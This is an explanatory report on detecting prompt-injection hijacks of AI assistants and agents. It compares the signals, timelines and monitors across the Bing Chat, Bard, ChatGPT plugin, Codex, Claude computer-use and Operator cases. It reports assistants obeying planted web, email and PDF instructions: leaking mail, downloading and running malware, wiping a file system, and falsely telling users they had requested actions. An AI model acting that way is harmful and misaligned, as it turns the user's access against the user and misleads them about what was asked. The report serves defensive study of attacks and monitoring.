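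Anthropic also restricts the exact addresses Claude can fetch. According to the *Web fetch tool* documentation, Claude can use only addresses that the user provided or that came from earlier searches and fetches. Anthropic still warns developers about combining the tool with both untrusted content and sensitive data. In July 2026, Willison reported that a researcher, Ayush Paul, had found a gap in these rules and got Claude to leak a user's name, home city and employer. Anthropic closed the gap by no longer letting the tool follow links inside pages it had fetched.

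These rules cover images and links in the assistant's own window, but other software can load addresses too. PromptArmor warns that messaging apps such as Slack and Telegram may fetch a preview of any link an assistant posts, which sends the same kind of request as a click. A company that connects an assistant to a messaging app therefore needs to check links before the assistant posts them, or turn previews off.

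A company may also protect one product and not another. In June 2025, Google said that Gemini in Workspace and the Gemini app did not display external images. The same month, according to SC Media, the security company Noma reported a leak through images, known as GeminiJack, in Gemini Enterprise, a separate product for searching company data. Google resolved the leak by November, again without disclosing the technical details of the fix.

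Rehberger raised the same concern about OpenAI, whose first protection for ChatGPT, in December 2023, was missing from the Mac and iPhone apps. On 21 April 2026, less than three months after OpenAI explained its new link check, PromptArmor reported a leak in Codex, OpenAI's agent for coding and everyday tasks. In PromptArmor's *Codex Exfiltrates Connector Data*, a user asks Codex to review some emails, and a planted instruction in one of them makes it send out the full text of others through an image. Codex did not display the emails during the review, so the user could not spot the planted text. OpenAI fixed the leak before PromptArmor published its account on 21 May. PromptArmor doesn't say whether Codex lacked the link check or the leak got past it.

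## Signs in the action log when Claude downloaded and ran malware

Claude's computer-use agent could start programs on the user's machine, unlike Bing Chat and Bard. Its action log gives a much more detailed record of a hijack than a chat transcript does.

Embrace The Red had published Rehberger's demonstration by 25 October 2024, three days after Anthropic released computer use. Rehberger set up a command-and-control server, which lets its operator send commands to infected machines, and made a program to connect a machine to it. He put the program online, along with a web page containing a planted instruction for the computer to download a "support tool" and launch it.

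### What the user had asked for

The text of the post doesn't quote the request that began the session. It describes Claude opening Firefox, pasting in the page's address and following the instructions on the page. The simplest reading is that Rehberger only told Claude to visit the page. In that case, his request doesn't explain what Claude did after the page loaded.

If the user had told Claude to do whatever the page said, the download would have followed from the request, and the same log would not look suspicious. An investigator therefore needs the user's exact words as well as the log.

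### The timeline

This is the sequence that Embrace The Red describes, judged against a request to open the page:

| Step | Where it would leave a record | Ordinary in honest work? | Follows from the request? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude opens Firefox and goes to the page | Clicks, typed text and a screenshot of the planted instruction | Yes | Yes |
| It clicks the link and downloads the file | A click, and perhaps a screenshot of the download | Yes, when the user wants a file | No |
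| It fails to find the file in the download folder | A failed step | Yes | No |
| It searches for the file | A typed command and its result | Yes | No |
| It makes the file executable, so that the machine can run it | A typed command naming the file | Yes, when installing software | No |
| It runs the file | A typed command | Yes, when installing software | No |
| The machine connects to Rehberger's server | Network traffic and the server's own records, but not the action log | Programs often make connections | No |

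Most of these steps would have looked normal in another session. *The Dawn of GUI Agent* (Hu, Ouyang and colleagues, 2024) reproduces the standing instructions in Anthropic's demo, which told Claude that it could install applications. In *Initial explorations of Anthropic’s new Computer Use capability*, published on launch day, Willison (2024) described having Claude install a video tool and compile and run two small programs. An alarm triggered by every new program would have gone off in those sessions too.

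Claude's search for the missing file isn't suspicious either. Anthropic's *Developing a computer use model* reports that the model corrected itself and retried when it met an obstacle. This behavior is normally desirable, but here it helped the attacker.

Claude could also stray from a task without an attacker. While Anthropic was recording a coding demonstration, Claude left the task to look at photos of Yellowstone National Park. In Rehberger's case, by contrast, the unrequested action matched something Claude had just read. An unrequested action that also matches a sentence on the page is a much better sign of a hijack than an action that meets only one of those conditions.

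A screenshot from the demonstration shows both parts of that signal at once, with Claude's commands on the left and the planted page, still open in Firefox, on the right. According to Hu and colleagues, Claude saw the desktop only through screenshots and did not read a page's underlying code. In the browser, it would not have seen the hidden comment that hijacked Bing Chat, and a person could usually read any instruction that Claude could read there.

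The log also included Claude's remarks about what it was doing, but these revealed little. Before searching for the file, it wrote "Let me use the bash tool" (bash is the program that runs typed commands), which it might also have written before any legitimate task. The log would not necessarily contain a screenshot of every step, because Hu and colleagues found that Claude took screenshots only when it judged them necessary.

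### The first mismatch and the last chance to stop

The mismatch was clear when Claude clicked the download link. The screenshot before the click already contained a warning sign, because few web pages tell the computer to launch something. But a page can contain such an instruction without affecting the assistant, and the click was the first evidence that Claude was acting on it.

Stopping the application at any point before it ran the file would certainly have prevented harm, because downloading a program and making it executable do no damage by themselves. Once the program was running, a firewall that blocked unknown servers could still have kept Rehberger from taking control, but a different program might have deleted or altered files without connecting to anything.

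After clicking the link and before running the file, Claude looked in the download folder, searched for the file and changed its permissions. It could have stopped at any of these steps. The permission change was probably the best place for an automatic check, because nothing harmful had happened yet and the log already contained a file that had just arrived from the web, an attempt to make it runnable and a request that didn't mention software. That combination should be much rarer in legitimate work than a download alone.

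A person watching the log would have had to act quickly to stop the attack, because the agent, as Anthropic describes it, repeats its cycle of requests and results without user input. Rehberger did not publish how long each step took.

The action log also leaves out what happened after the program started. Once the machine connected, Rehberger opened a remote session on it and found his program in the download folder. He sent the commands for this himself, so they did not pass through Claude. An investigator would need the machine's own records of processes and network connections to find out what the intruder did.

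### What a refusal is worth

Rehberger's page got Claude to run a typed command on the first try. But when he tried to have Claude download the program with a typed command, it objected to untrusted addresses and to other potentially dangerous actions, including the use of a download tool called wget. Claude raised no reported objection when the planted instruction led it to download the file through Firefox. The program was just as dangerous either way, so Claude was objecting to the download method rather than to what the program would do.

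The complaint about wget may not have been a sign of suspicion, because the demo's standing instructions, which the blogger Durner quotes, told Claude to use curl instead. An objection to an untrusted address is better evidence of suspicion, because it concerns where the file came from.

A refusal is useful to the machine's owner because Claude states it in plain words before the action, and because it points to the content Claude was reading at the time. An owner who finds a refusal should treat it as a sign of a possible attack, look at the page and check whether other sessions have visited it, even though nothing bad happened in this session.

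But a detector that relied on refusals would mostly find attacks that had failed. Claude apparently didn't object in Rehberger's successful run, so a log without an objection is almost no evidence that the session was safe. Claude must also refuse in some sessions with no attack, for example when a user wants an unfamiliar installer from an unfamiliar site. Nobody has published how often Claude objected in such cases in 2024, so the false-alarm rate is unknown.

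Refusals also vary between models. *The Blind Spot of Agent Safety* (2026) describes a test in which two Claude models were shown the same planted pop-up asking for authorisation to change the user's favourites. Claude 4.5 Opus logged an explicit warning that the pop-up appeared potentially malicious, then ignored it. Claude 4.5 Sonnet took it for a genuine security dialog and clicked to authorise the change, calmly explaining in its log why the click was necessary. A company that switched models could therefore see refusals disappear from its logs without any drop in attacks.

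### What a provider could have seen

A provider can compare sessions from many customers, and Anthropic received both the objections and the later successful attempt. Anthropic said at launch that it had developed classifiers to identify when someone was using the feature and whether harm was occurring.

If Anthropic had compared Rehberger's attempts in order, it would have seen several sessions in which Claude visited a page on the same site and objected to downloading a program. In the next session, Claude visited a slightly different page on that site, downloaded the program without objecting and ran it. Each refusal is minor on its own, but together with the success they look like somebody improving an attack. The site's address would link the sessions even if they came from different accounts.

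The pattern can be innocent. A developer whose installer keeps failing will also retry it with small changes, and security researchers produce the same sequence for good reasons, as Rehberger did. The comparison would be most useful if an unconnected customer's session later reached the same page, because a provider that had noticed the earlier tests could then block the page or warn that customer.

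This would require the provider to search across customers' screenshots, which may contain private material, before deleting them. There is no public record of whether Anthropic's classifiers flagged any of Rehberger's sessions.

### A PDF with a destructive command

The security company HiddenLayer published a similar test on 24 October 2024. *Indirect Prompt Injection of Claude Computer Use* (Martin, 2024) describes a user who asks Claude to open a PDF of instructions in the home directory and set up a software environment. The PDF also contained a planted instruction to run a command that would delete every file on the system. Claude recognised the command as dangerous and stopped. It then followed a disguised version of the instruction in another attempt and deleted the whole file system.

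This case is harder to judge than Rehberger's because the user had told Claude to follow the document, so running its commands was part of the task. A check that flagged Claude simply for following a document's instructions would have raised a false alarm every time someone used a legitimate setup guide. The warning sign was this command's effect, since erasing a computer is not part of setting it up.

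There was also far less time to stop the deletion. Rehberger's attack took several steps after the first clear mismatch, but the deletion took a single command, so the first clear sign and the last chance to stop it were in practically the same log entry.

The deletion could also have destroyed the evidence. Anthropic's demo ran the desktop and the program that passed Claude's requests to it in the same container, an isolated environment that behaves like a small separate computer. A log stored there would probably have been deleted too, leaving Anthropic's copy as the main record. A machine's owner should therefore keep the action log somewhere the agent cannot write to.

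*The Blind Spot of Agent Safety* includes a case in which comparing the agent's actions with the user's request would not expose the attack. The user asks the agent to download a script from an email and run it to change the look of the terminal, the window for typed commands. The script secretly sends out passwords and keys. Every action in the log matches what the user asked for, and only the contents of the script reveal the theft. Claude 4.5 Opus avoided the harm in all three runs, while Claude 4.5 Sonnet avoided it in none.

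### How far the two tests go

Rehberger attacked Anthropic's demo and HiddenLayer used the container that came with it, so neither test ran on a computer that someone used for work. A company laptop might have had security software that blocked an unknown program, but it would also have had email, documents and saved passwords worth stealing.

Nobody was trying to catch either attack. Rehberger was watching his own server for a connection, as an attacker would. The timeline shows when a defender could have noticed the hijack, but not whether a person busy with other work or a detector tuned to avoid false alarms would have noticed it.

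Neither test measured a success rate, but Li, Zhou and colleagues (2025) measured one for a similar attack a few months later in *Commercial LLM Agents Are Already Vulnerable to Simple Yet Dangerous Attacks*. They presented an executable file to Claude's computer-use agent as a VPN client, software that makes a private connection to a network, and hosted it on a website they deliberately made look suspicious. They planted a Reddit post that directed the agent to the site. The agent downloaded and ran the file in all 10 trials.

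Ten trials is a small sample. If the true success rate were 74 percent, ten successes in a row would still happen about one time in twenty. The result also covers only cases in which the agent had already reached the planted post, so it doesn't measure how often an ordinary session would come across one. Even so, the result makes it unlikely that Rehberger's success was a fluke. Later researchers have measured success rates against newer agents on a much larger scale.

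In another experiment by Li and colleagues, Claude's agent gave credit card details to a fake shop in all 10 trials when it arrived through a Reddit post, but in none of the 10 trials when the researchers gave it the shop's address directly. They conclude that the agent trusted the site more because it had come from a well-known platform. A useful log therefore has to include the pages the agent visited on the way, not only the final site.

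### Anthropic's warnings at launch

Anthropic had warned of this kind of attack before either test. On launch day, Willison found a large red "Caution" box in both the documentation and the demo's instructions. It contained the same warning about commands in web content that Anthropic still gives. The demo also displayed a warning never to provide access to sensitive accounts or data, because malicious web content could hijack Claude. Anthropic encouraged developers to start with low-risk tasks.

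Anthropic had also tried to make the models more resistant to prompt injections by building internal test sets of them and training the models on such attacks, according to its October 2024 documentation, quoted by Willison (2024). It still advised developers to run computer use on a dedicated virtual machine (a simulated computer kept apart from the real one), limit access to sensitive data, restrict internet access to the domains a task required and keep a person involved in sensitive tasks.

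A dedicated machine would have limited the damage to a computer the owner could throw away, but it would not have prevented either hijack. Restricting the domains Claude could reach could have stopped Rehberger's attack at either of two points, by blocking the page or the connection to his server. It would not have stopped HiddenLayer's PDF, which was already on the machine and contained a command that needed no network.

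A person asked to confirm each sensitive step could have stopped both attacks, depending on what they were told. Rehberger (2024), in *Trust No AI*, recommends showing the user what action the assistant is about to take, and with what data. The user might have quickly agreed if asked only whether to run a support tool, but would have had a reason to refuse if also told that the tool and the request to run it came from an unknown website.

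Rehberger (2025) writes in *Agentic ProbLLMs* that Anthropic closed his report of the attack as "Informative" because its disclaimer already covered the risk, and suggested limiting the internet addresses from which a customer's API key would work. An API key is a secret code that lets an application use Claude at the key owner's expense. The demo's container held one, so an attacker had something to steal even if the machine held no personal files. Rehberger concluded that customers and developers would have to protect themselves.

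That criticism is a little harsh, since the product was experimental and Anthropic had described the danger accurately and prominently. But developers had to notice an attack in progress themselves, without an automatic alert. Anthropic later added one. Its 2025 documentation describes classifiers that check screenshots for planted instructions and, when they find a likely one, steer Claude to ask the user before its next action. On Rehberger's timeline, a successful detection would have come before Claude clicked the download link.

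heise online's *39C3* reports that at the end of 2025, Rehberger was still advising companies to isolate coding agents in containers and to assume that an attacker could take them over. Some of Anthropic's products have since moved away from isolation. In 2026, Anthropic warns users of Claude Code, its programming agent, that computer use runs on their actual desktop. The user approves each application that Claude may control, and Claude checks each action and flags possible injections. If those checks missed an attack like Rehberger's, the malware would run on the computer where the user keeps their files.

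## What changed in the signals once assistants could act

Assistants could act for their users well before Claude operated a computer. In March 2023, OpenAI introduced plugins, which connected ChatGPT to outside services such as the travel site Expedia and Zapier, which automates tasks across email, files and other applications. OpenAI's *ChatGPT plugins* described plugins as letting the model perform "safe, constrained actions" at a user's explicit request. OpenAI's testers had already found that plugins without safeguards could send fraudulent emails and carry out prompt injections.

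Two months later, a web page made ChatGPT read a user's email, although the user had not asked it to. ChatGPT still only wrote text, like Bing Chat and Bard, but some of that text now started other programs.

### The plugin case

Rehberger first noticed the problem when ChatGPT read a web page through WebPilot, a plugin that fetches pages, and text on the page made it do something harmless, which was to search for flights through Expedia. Tom's Hardware's *ChatGPT Plugins Open Security Holes From PDFs, Websites and More* reproduced this by planting an instruction in a copy of one of the site's own articles. The reporter asked only for a summary, and ChatGPT summarised the article correctly. It then told the reporter, "You mentioned that you want to find" a flight from Seattle to Hawaii, and launched Expedia.

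That false claim about the user is a useful warning sign because a program can check it against what the user typed. It also fits Ye and colleagues' later finding that a model can represent planted text as the user's own.

Rehberger ran a more serious test with Zapier, which could read a user's mail once given access. Embrace the Red's *ChatGPT Plugin Exploit Explained* describes the steps. The user asked ChatGPT to open a page through WebPilot, and the page contained a planted instruction. Following that instruction, ChatGPT called Zapier to fetch the user's latest email. It then summarised the email, put the summary into a web address and called WebPilot again to open that address, which sent the summary to Rehberger's server. The user did not approve any of these later steps after asking for the page.

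The attack was visible in the chat window. *Let ChatGPT visit a website and have your email stolen* (Willison, 2023) quotes ChatGPT as writing "Now, let's proceed to the next steps as per the instructions" before listing those steps, although the user had given no such instructions. The planted text had told ChatGPT to write nothing except a line announcing the attack, so ChatGPT revealed more than the attacker wanted. A model that followed the planted text more closely would have been harder to catch.

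A log of the calls would have listed WebPilot, Zapier and WebPilot again. An innocent request can produce the same order, such as asking ChatGPT to read a page about a conference, find the organiser's email and open the registration link inside it. The attack differed because the user had asked for none of this and the web address in the last call contained text from a private email. Blocking the Zapier call would have kept the email out of the conversation, and blocking only the second WebPilot call would still have kept it from Rehberger.

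Security engineers call a program in ChatGPT's position a confused deputy, because somebody else tricks it into using its authority. Rehberger named the attack cross-plugin request forgery, after an older one in which a web page makes a visitor's browser send commands to another site. The older attack is mainly dangerous when the command changes something. Embrace the Red's *OpenAI Removes the "Chat with Code" Plugin From Store* points out that with plugins, reading is risky too, since a hijacked ChatGPT has several ways to send out what it has read. A monitor that watched only for purchases and deletions would have missed the Zapier call.

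Zapier quickly added a confirmation step that required the user to be signed in. Without the sign-in, a hijacked ChatGPT could have followed the confirmation link itself. The step also gave users a new warning signal, since someone who had asked for a web page would have had good reason to refuse a request to read their mail. But in *How to avoid Cross Plugin Request Forgery*, a post on OpenAI's developer forum, Saif complained that approving each request made the product worse to use and asked whether anyone had found a middle ground.

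Other plugins had no such step. Embrace the Red's *Plugin Vulnerabilities* describes a web page that used the Chat with Code plugin to make all of a user's private GitHub repositories public. OpenAI's rules by then required plugins to get confirmation before acting, but its reviewers did not seem to enforce this. OpenAI removed the plugin only after a user complained publicly that ChatGPT had posted something on GitHub by itself, which appears to have been an accident rather than an attack.

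In November 2023, MITRE (2023) announced that it had added a ChatGPT plugin leak to its catalogue as a case study. The case study covers Rehberger's Expedia test, and MITRE describes the danger as planted text running plugins "that do not match a user request". That mismatch is the most important signal once an assistant can act.

### The five cases compared

The table below describes each attack as the researchers ran it. An "act by the user" is anything the attacker still needed the user to do after the hijack, other than continue an ordinary session.

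| Case | Did harm need an act by the user? | First sign a person could see | First sign a machine could record | Last useful moment to stop | Evidence left afterwards |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bing phishing | Yes, following a link and typing a password | An unrequested prize | The instruction hidden in the page | Before the user submitted the password | The conversation, the page if unchanged, the visit to the phishing site |
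| Bing image leak | No | In the chat, a line announcing the attack, which a real attacker would omit | The planted instruction on the page | Before the browser requested the image | The conversation, the browser's request, the attacker's log |
| Bard leak | No | The odd demands in the shared document | The same document as Bard read it | Before the reply reached the browser | The document in Drive, the reply, the image request, the attacker's log |
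| ChatGPT plugins | No | ChatGPT's description of steps the user had not requested | The page text that WebPilot returned | Before the second WebPilot call | The conversation, the plugin calls, the attacker's log |
| Claude's computer use | No | The instruction on the web page | The screenshot of that page | Before Claude ran the file | The action log, the downloaded file, the machine's process and network records |

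The rows are ordered by what the assistant could do, from talking to acting, because that mattered more than when it came out. This differs slightly from date order, since the plugin case came four months before the Bard leak.

### From persuasive language to a sequence of actions

Bing Chat had to be persuasive in the phishing test because the attacker needed the user to do something. The image leaks didn't require the user to act, and their strongest warning sign was a single web request. With plugins and Claude, the strongest sign was a series of actions, most of which would have looked ordinary on their own.

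Greshake and colleagues had already warned in their original paper that an assistant able to read and send email might allow attacks with no person involved.

Attackers in the plugin and Claude cases had no use for urgency, flattery or free gifts, so signals based on persuading the user largely vanished. Some persuasion now targets the assistant instead, through the incoming content. *Designing agents to resist prompt injection*, from OpenAI, reproduces a 2025 attack email that looks like routine office business and assures the assistant it has permission to fetch employee records. The user may never read such an email, but a provider can scan it.

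Attackers can also go back to persuading the user. WithSecure's *When your AI Assistant has an evil twin* describes an attack on Google's Gemini. The researchers found that Google had blocked the automatic ways of sending data out, so they had to make Gemini talk the user into submitting a supposed activation code. A company that closes off automatic leaks should therefore expect more attacks like the Bing phishing and keep watching for suspicious language.

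Several signals were new. A tool call could conflict with the user's request, and the order of calls could show private data being collected just before an outgoing request. Claude's log also included refusals and failed steps. Some changes outlasted the conversation. By 2024, OpenAI had retired plugins, but Embrace the Red's *Automatic Tool Invocation when Browsing with ChatGPT* shows that text on a web page could still make ChatGPT create an image, or add and delete its stored memories about the user. Unlike the Bing Chat hijack, a false memory affects later conversations that never touch the page, so the cause of odd behaviour in one session may be in an earlier one.

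Because of these lasting effects, watching for leaks is not enough. Willison calls the combination of access to private data, exposure to untrusted content and a way to communicate externally the "lethal trifecta". The Bard and plugin leaks needed all three. But Willison notes that the trifecta covers only data theft, and he prefers the Agents Rule of Two because it also covers an agent's ability to change things. HiddenLayer's PDF made Claude delete files without sending anything out, so monitoring outgoing data would not have detected the attack.

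Two signals stayed constant through all five cases. One was the planted text, which the assistant had to read before the attack could proceed. Sometimes the text itself was the same. According to Embrace the Red's *ZombAI Exploit with OpenHands*, the instruction that had hijacked Claude also worked, unchanged, on a different agent in 2025. A scanner with a copy of the published text could have recognised it, though an attacker could easily have reworded it.

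The other signal that stayed the same was a mismatch between what the user wanted and what the assistant did. Bing Chat changed the subject. In the plugin case, the assistant opened a mailbox after the user asked for a web page. A program can test for the second mismatch more easily because it doesn't have to decide where a conversation could naturally have gone.

In the phishing case, the last chance to stop the attack was the user's decision whether to type a password. Once assistants could act, that chance came inside the software, where only an automatic check or a deliberate pause could intervene. ChatGPT's image leak shows that such a point can go unguarded for months. Rehberger reported the leak on 9 April 2023, and OpenAI replied, according to *ChatGPT Plugins*, that displaying images this way was a feature and that it planned no change. Embrace the Red's *OpenAI Begins Tackling ChatGPT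 Data Leak Vulnerability* reports that in December, ChatGPT's web app began to check image addresses with an OpenAI service before displaying them.

### Why the account may look normal

Online services already have ways to spot a stolen account. Google's *Respond to security alerts* says Google sends a warning when someone signs in on a new device, and tells the user to check the device type, time and location. Google's *Investigate suspicious activity on your account* also lists as warning signs any changes to a username, password or security setting that the user didn't make. These signs work because a thief usually connects from another machine in another place, and may change the password to keep the owner out.

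A hijacked assistant doesn't need to do any of this, because the user has already signed in. *Session Management*, part of the identity guidelines from the US standards agency NIST, explains that a session lets someone keep using a service without signing in again. Plugins with access to private accounts commonly used OAuth, which lets one service act in an account at another without learning the password. Rehberger found that 51 of the 445 approved plugins used it. In the Zapier test, ChatGPT would have relied on permission the user had granted earlier, just as it did in sessions that weren't hijacked.

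An agent in the user's own browser should be even harder to distinguish from the user. OpenAI's *Continuously hardening ChatGPT Atlas against prompt injection attacks* (2025) says the agent in its Atlas browser clicks and types "just as you would", with the same context and data. Its requests to a website would probably come from the user's usual device and location, in a valid session.

The absence of these signs is an inference, because the researchers did not measure account signals in any of the demonstrations and published no sign-in records. An agent that runs on its provider's servers might well connect from an unfamiliar location, but it would do the same when nothing was wrong, so the location would be weak evidence of a hijack.

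A company's network records may look normal too. Radware's *ZombieAgent* describes an attack in which an email made ChatGPT leak private data. The data left from OpenAI's servers, not the user's machine, so the company's network monitoring would have had no outgoing request to inspect. OpenAI fixed the problem in mid-December 2025, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *New Zero-Click Attack Lets ChatGPT User Steal Data*.

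The Bing phishing is different because an attacker who obtained the user's password would have had to sign in with it, probably from a new device, and might have triggered a warning. The same could happen after any hijack that exposed a password, including the one that gave Rehberger remote control of Claude's machine. It could also happen when an attacker breaks into an account without hijacking the assistant. SC Media's *ChatGPT 0-click plugin exploit risked leak of private GitHub repos* describes plugin flaws that let an attacker into the victim's account on sites such as GitHub. In those cases, an unfamiliar device or location would be worth checking.

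Signs based on activity inside an account are more promising for detecting hijacked assistants. Google sends a warning when an account sends an unusual number of emails, which might catch an assistant spreading spam but would not have caught ChatGPT reading one message. Making every private repository public at once is rare enough that GitHub could reasonably have questioned it, whoever gave the command.

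NIST's guidelines also cover monitoring during a session, using signals such as typing rhythm. Software doesn't type like a person, so the rhythm might reveal an agent, but it would presumably be the same whether the agent was following its user or an attacker. An investigator who finds a clean sign-in history can therefore rule out some kinds of account theft, but not a hijack.

### Whether tools help or hurt detection

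The argument that tools help detection is that some attacks can't succeed without certain actions, whatever the assistant says or leaves unsaid. The persuasive language in Bing Chat was optional, but an attacker who wants a private email has to make the assistant fetch it, and one who wants malware on a machine has to get it running.

Actions are also easier to judge than conversation, where a friendly question about tomorrow's plans may or may not be part of an attack. A tool call has a name, inputs and a time, so a program can hold it while comparing it with the user's request. Some rules don't require the program to interpret the request. Rehberger recommends that an assistant not use sensitive tools automatically once it has read untrusted content. That rule would have stopped the Zapier call even if nobody had recognised the planted text.

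Tools also leave evidence in more places. OpenAI, WebPilot and Zapier each handled part of the plugin attack, so an attacker would have found it hard to remove every trace. On this view, assistants that can act are easier to police than ones that can only talk, as in the phishing conversation.

The opposing argument is that the user's decision was a good detector. A person who received the gift-card offer could hesitate, check the address or ask a friend, any of which could stop the attack. The plugin attack gave the user no such chance. ChatGPT announced its plan, but the user would have had to read the announcement and stop ChatGPT within the same reply. Claude's deletion of a file system took a single command. When harm follows this quickly, an alarm that sounds a few seconds late cannot prevent it.

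A detector that flags every unexpected action will raise false alarms, because assistants often act unexpectedly during ordinary work too. ChatGPT's accidental GitHub post would have looked just like a hijack. *The unauthorized tool call problem* (2026) shows that, even without an attacker, a model can call a tool its developer never gave it, and that the provider's system may let the call through. Rehberger acknowledges that even strict tracking of untrusted content leaves a risk of random tool calls.

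Comparing an agent's actions with the user's request becomes less useful as requests get broader. Opening a mailbox isn't part of summarizing a web page. But if the user has asked an agent to deal with the day's messages, reading mail, opening links and sending replies all fit the request, and an attacker can use any of them. Timing can also make the comparison harder. MITRE records a Gemini case in which the planted instruction took effect only after the user's next message, to get around limits on automatic tool use. A rule against using sensitive tools after reading untrusted content has a similar problem with a browsing agent, which does almost everything after reading a web page.

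Both arguments can be right, because a detector can identify more hijacks even as fewer are stopped before they do harm. In an invented example, 100 hijacks happen in a chat-only assistant. A detector catches 50 in time and users see through another 30, so 80 do no harm. Another 100 happen in an assistant with tools. The detector identifies 90 of them, but only 60 before the harmful action, and users have no chance to catch the rest, so only 60 do no harm.

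The published cases support the first argument for investigation, since Claude's log allows a more complete step-by-step reconstruction than the Bing Chat transcripts do. The second argument is stronger for prevention, at least with products that run an action without checking it first. Zapier's fix suggests that returning decisions about sensitive actions to the user can restore much of what a product lost.

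For a fair test, researchers would give the same assistant the same tasks and planted goals, once with tools and once with only a chat window. They would also need harmless sessions, including some with accidental tool calls and broad requests. They would set the detector to the same false-alarm rate in both versions, then count how many attacks the detector or users unaware of the security test stopped before harm. They would also record the time between the first detectable sign and the harm.

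If more attacks were stopped in time in the version with tools, even under broad requests, that would support the first argument. If the detector identified more attacks but fewer were stopped, that would support the second. If the improvement appeared only under narrow requests, that would be evidence for using tools on simple errands and against giving them to agents with broad discretion. The five demonstrations can't settle this because they used different products and attacks.

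## How well planted instructions can be detected on the way in

Microsoft seems not to have checked the pages that Bing Chat read. Greshake and colleagues explained in 2023 why adding a filter isn't an easy fix. A filter that can understand a disguised instruction is probably a language model trained to follow instructions, so the page might steer the filter as well as the assistant. A simpler filter would be harder to steer but might miss text that an attacker had encoded.

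Developers have tried three ways around this dilemma. Some train the assistant itself to recognise planted instructions. Others add a monitor, a separate model that watches the assistant's screen and pauses the assistant when it detects a likely injection. A third method is to add a probe, a trained detector that scans tool results before the assistant acts on them.

A determined attacker can still get through. In *The Attacker Moves Second*, Nasr, Carlini and colleagues (2025) adapted their attacks to 12 published defences, four of them detectors, and got past most of the 12 more than 90 percent of the time. Many of the texts that fooled the detectors looked harmless out of context, so a stricter detector would also have flagged many more harmless texts. Nasr and colleagues still consider detectors useful as one layer of defence, because they are easy to add and stop simpler attacks.

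### Training the assistant to recognise planted text

Anthropic's *Mitigating the risk of prompt injections in browser use*, published in November 2025, describes how Anthropic trains Claude to resist planted instructions. During reinforcement learning, Anthropic plants instructions in simulated web pages, some of them worded to sound official or urgent, and rewards Claude for identifying them and refusing to comply. According to *Claude in Chrome is generally available*, Anthropic's 2026 post about its browser extension, any new attack that succeeds against a current model goes into a library, which Anthropic uses to train later models and its separate detectors.

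An assistant can compare a page with the user's request, which a filter that sees only the page cannot do. For example, a command to install software belongs in a setup guide but not in a recipe. But the model making this comparison is also the attacker's target.

Microsoft uses a technique it calls Spotlighting to help the model recognize text from outside. The application puts markers around the text, inserts a symbol between its words, or encodes all of it, and tells the model not to follow any instructions in it. Microsoft says this makes attacks less likely to succeed but doesn't guarantee that they will fail.

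OpenAI measured how much training and prompting helped Operator, an agent released in January 2025 that used a web browser through screenshots. The test in OpenAI's *Operator System Card* (2025) used 31 scenarios that had each fooled some earlier version of the model. With no protection, the model was susceptible in 62 percent of them. Prompting lowered this to 47 percent, and the final model was susceptible in 23 percent. OpenAI reviewed the remaining cases by hand and found only one truly concerning.

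One of OpenAI's examples shows that a model can partly recognise an attack. A user asked Operator to check Gmail, where an email told it to complete a survey. Operator asked the user before opening the link, which OpenAI counts as a success. But it also said the user had requested the survey, although the user's message did not mention one. A user in a hurry might have agreed. ChatGPT made a similar false claim in the plugin case.

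### The monitor beside Operator

OpenAI also gave Operator a monitor that paused the task when it detected a suspected injection on the screen. The user then chose whether to continue. In OpenAI's example, the warning appears alongside the inbox containing the suspicious email, so the user can look at the email before deciding.

OpenAI tested the monitor on 77 injection attempts from red-teaming sessions, in which testers act as attackers. OpenAI reported 99 percent recall and 90 percent precision. The monitor missed one attempt, which OpenAI called borderline and which did not fool Operator. It also raised 46 false alarms on 13,704 harmless screens from normal use.

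These were good results for early 2025, but 77 attempts is a small sample. A monitor with a true recall of 94 percent would still have about a 5 percent chance of missing at most one of 77 attempts.

After testers discovered new attacks in one session, OpenAI raised the monitor's recall from 79 to 99 percent in a single day. A developer can therefore improve a separate detector quickly, without retraining the assistant. Until that day, however, the monitor was missing about one attack in five. The 79 percent figure is probably a better guide to how it would have handled the next new attack, because OpenAI measured the 99 percent figure after adjusting the monitor.

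In March 2025, OpenAI made the same kind of check available to outside developers as an early warning for agents they built. It still recommended isolating those agents and regularly reviewing their actions. Operator also asked for confirmation before consequential actions, which could help when the monitor missed something.

### How many alarms would be real

The monitor caught 76 of the 77 attempts and raised 46 false alarms on the 13,704 harmless screens, which would make its precision about 62 percent if the two sets were combined. OpenAI must have calculated its published figure of 90 percent on a different mix of cases. Neither mix necessarily resembles what users encounter, so the false-alarm rate is a better starting point than precision.

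That rate is 46 divided by 13,704, or about 0.34 percent. The table shows the results of applying this rate and 99 percent recall to a million screens. The shares of hostile screens are assumptions chosen to show the effect, not measurements of the web.

| Assumed share of hostile screens | Attacks caught | False alarms | Share of alarms that are real |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in 100 | 9,900 | 3,323 | 75% |
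| 1 in 1,000 | 990 | 3,353 | 23% |
| 1 in 10,000 | 99 | 3,356 | 3% |

The number of false alarms hardly changes between rows because nearly all the screens are harmless in every row. For 90 percent of alarms to be real, about one screen in 34 would have to be hostile. That rate might occur during a security test, but it seems far too high for ordinary browsing.

If one screen in 1,000 is hostile, a screen that triggers the alarm is about 230 times as likely to be hostile as one picked at random. That makes the alarm useful to an analyst looking for attacks. But more than three out of four alarms would still be false, which could annoy users and lead them to click "continue" without looking. OpenAI has warned that frequent false alarms about links have this effect.

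The false alarm rate also applies to each screen, and a single task can involve many screens. If a task took 50 screens and false alarms occurred at random, about 15 percent of harmless tasks would be interrupted. In practice, the alarms would probably cluster on certain pages, such as articles about prompt injection, so most people would rarely see one, while a security researcher might see them often.

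Even a correct alarm shows only that hostile text was on the screen, so an investigator would still need the action log to find out whether the assistant followed it.

### Probes on what tools return

When Claude reads a web page or an email, the content arrives as the result of a tool call. Anthropic's probes scan that result before Claude acts on it.

Operator's monitor stopped the task, but Anthropic's probes let Claude continue. According to Anthropic, when a probe detects a likely attack, Claude receives a warning to treat the content with suspicion and, if needed, to check with the user. A false alarm therefore does little harm, since Claude can read the warning and carry on with a harmless task. But the defence still depends on Claude's judgement, and Claude sees the planted text as well as the warning.

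Microsoft's detector, Prompt Shields, is a classifier trained on known attacks in several languages. When it finds an attack, Microsoft leaves it to the developer's application to block the text or take some other defensive action. A company's security staff can also see the alerts in Microsoft's Defender portal and connect them with other signs of an attack. This is useful when a planted email has reached many employees, each of whom might otherwise see a single odd message.

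Anthropic's *System Card* for Claude Opus 5, published on 24 July 2026, has the most detailed results for probes. Anthropic tested its models with Shade, an automated attacker made by the security company Gray Swan that refines its attacks based on earlier attempts. In the computer-use test, Shade made 200 attempts in each of 14 scenarios, or 2,800 against each configuration.

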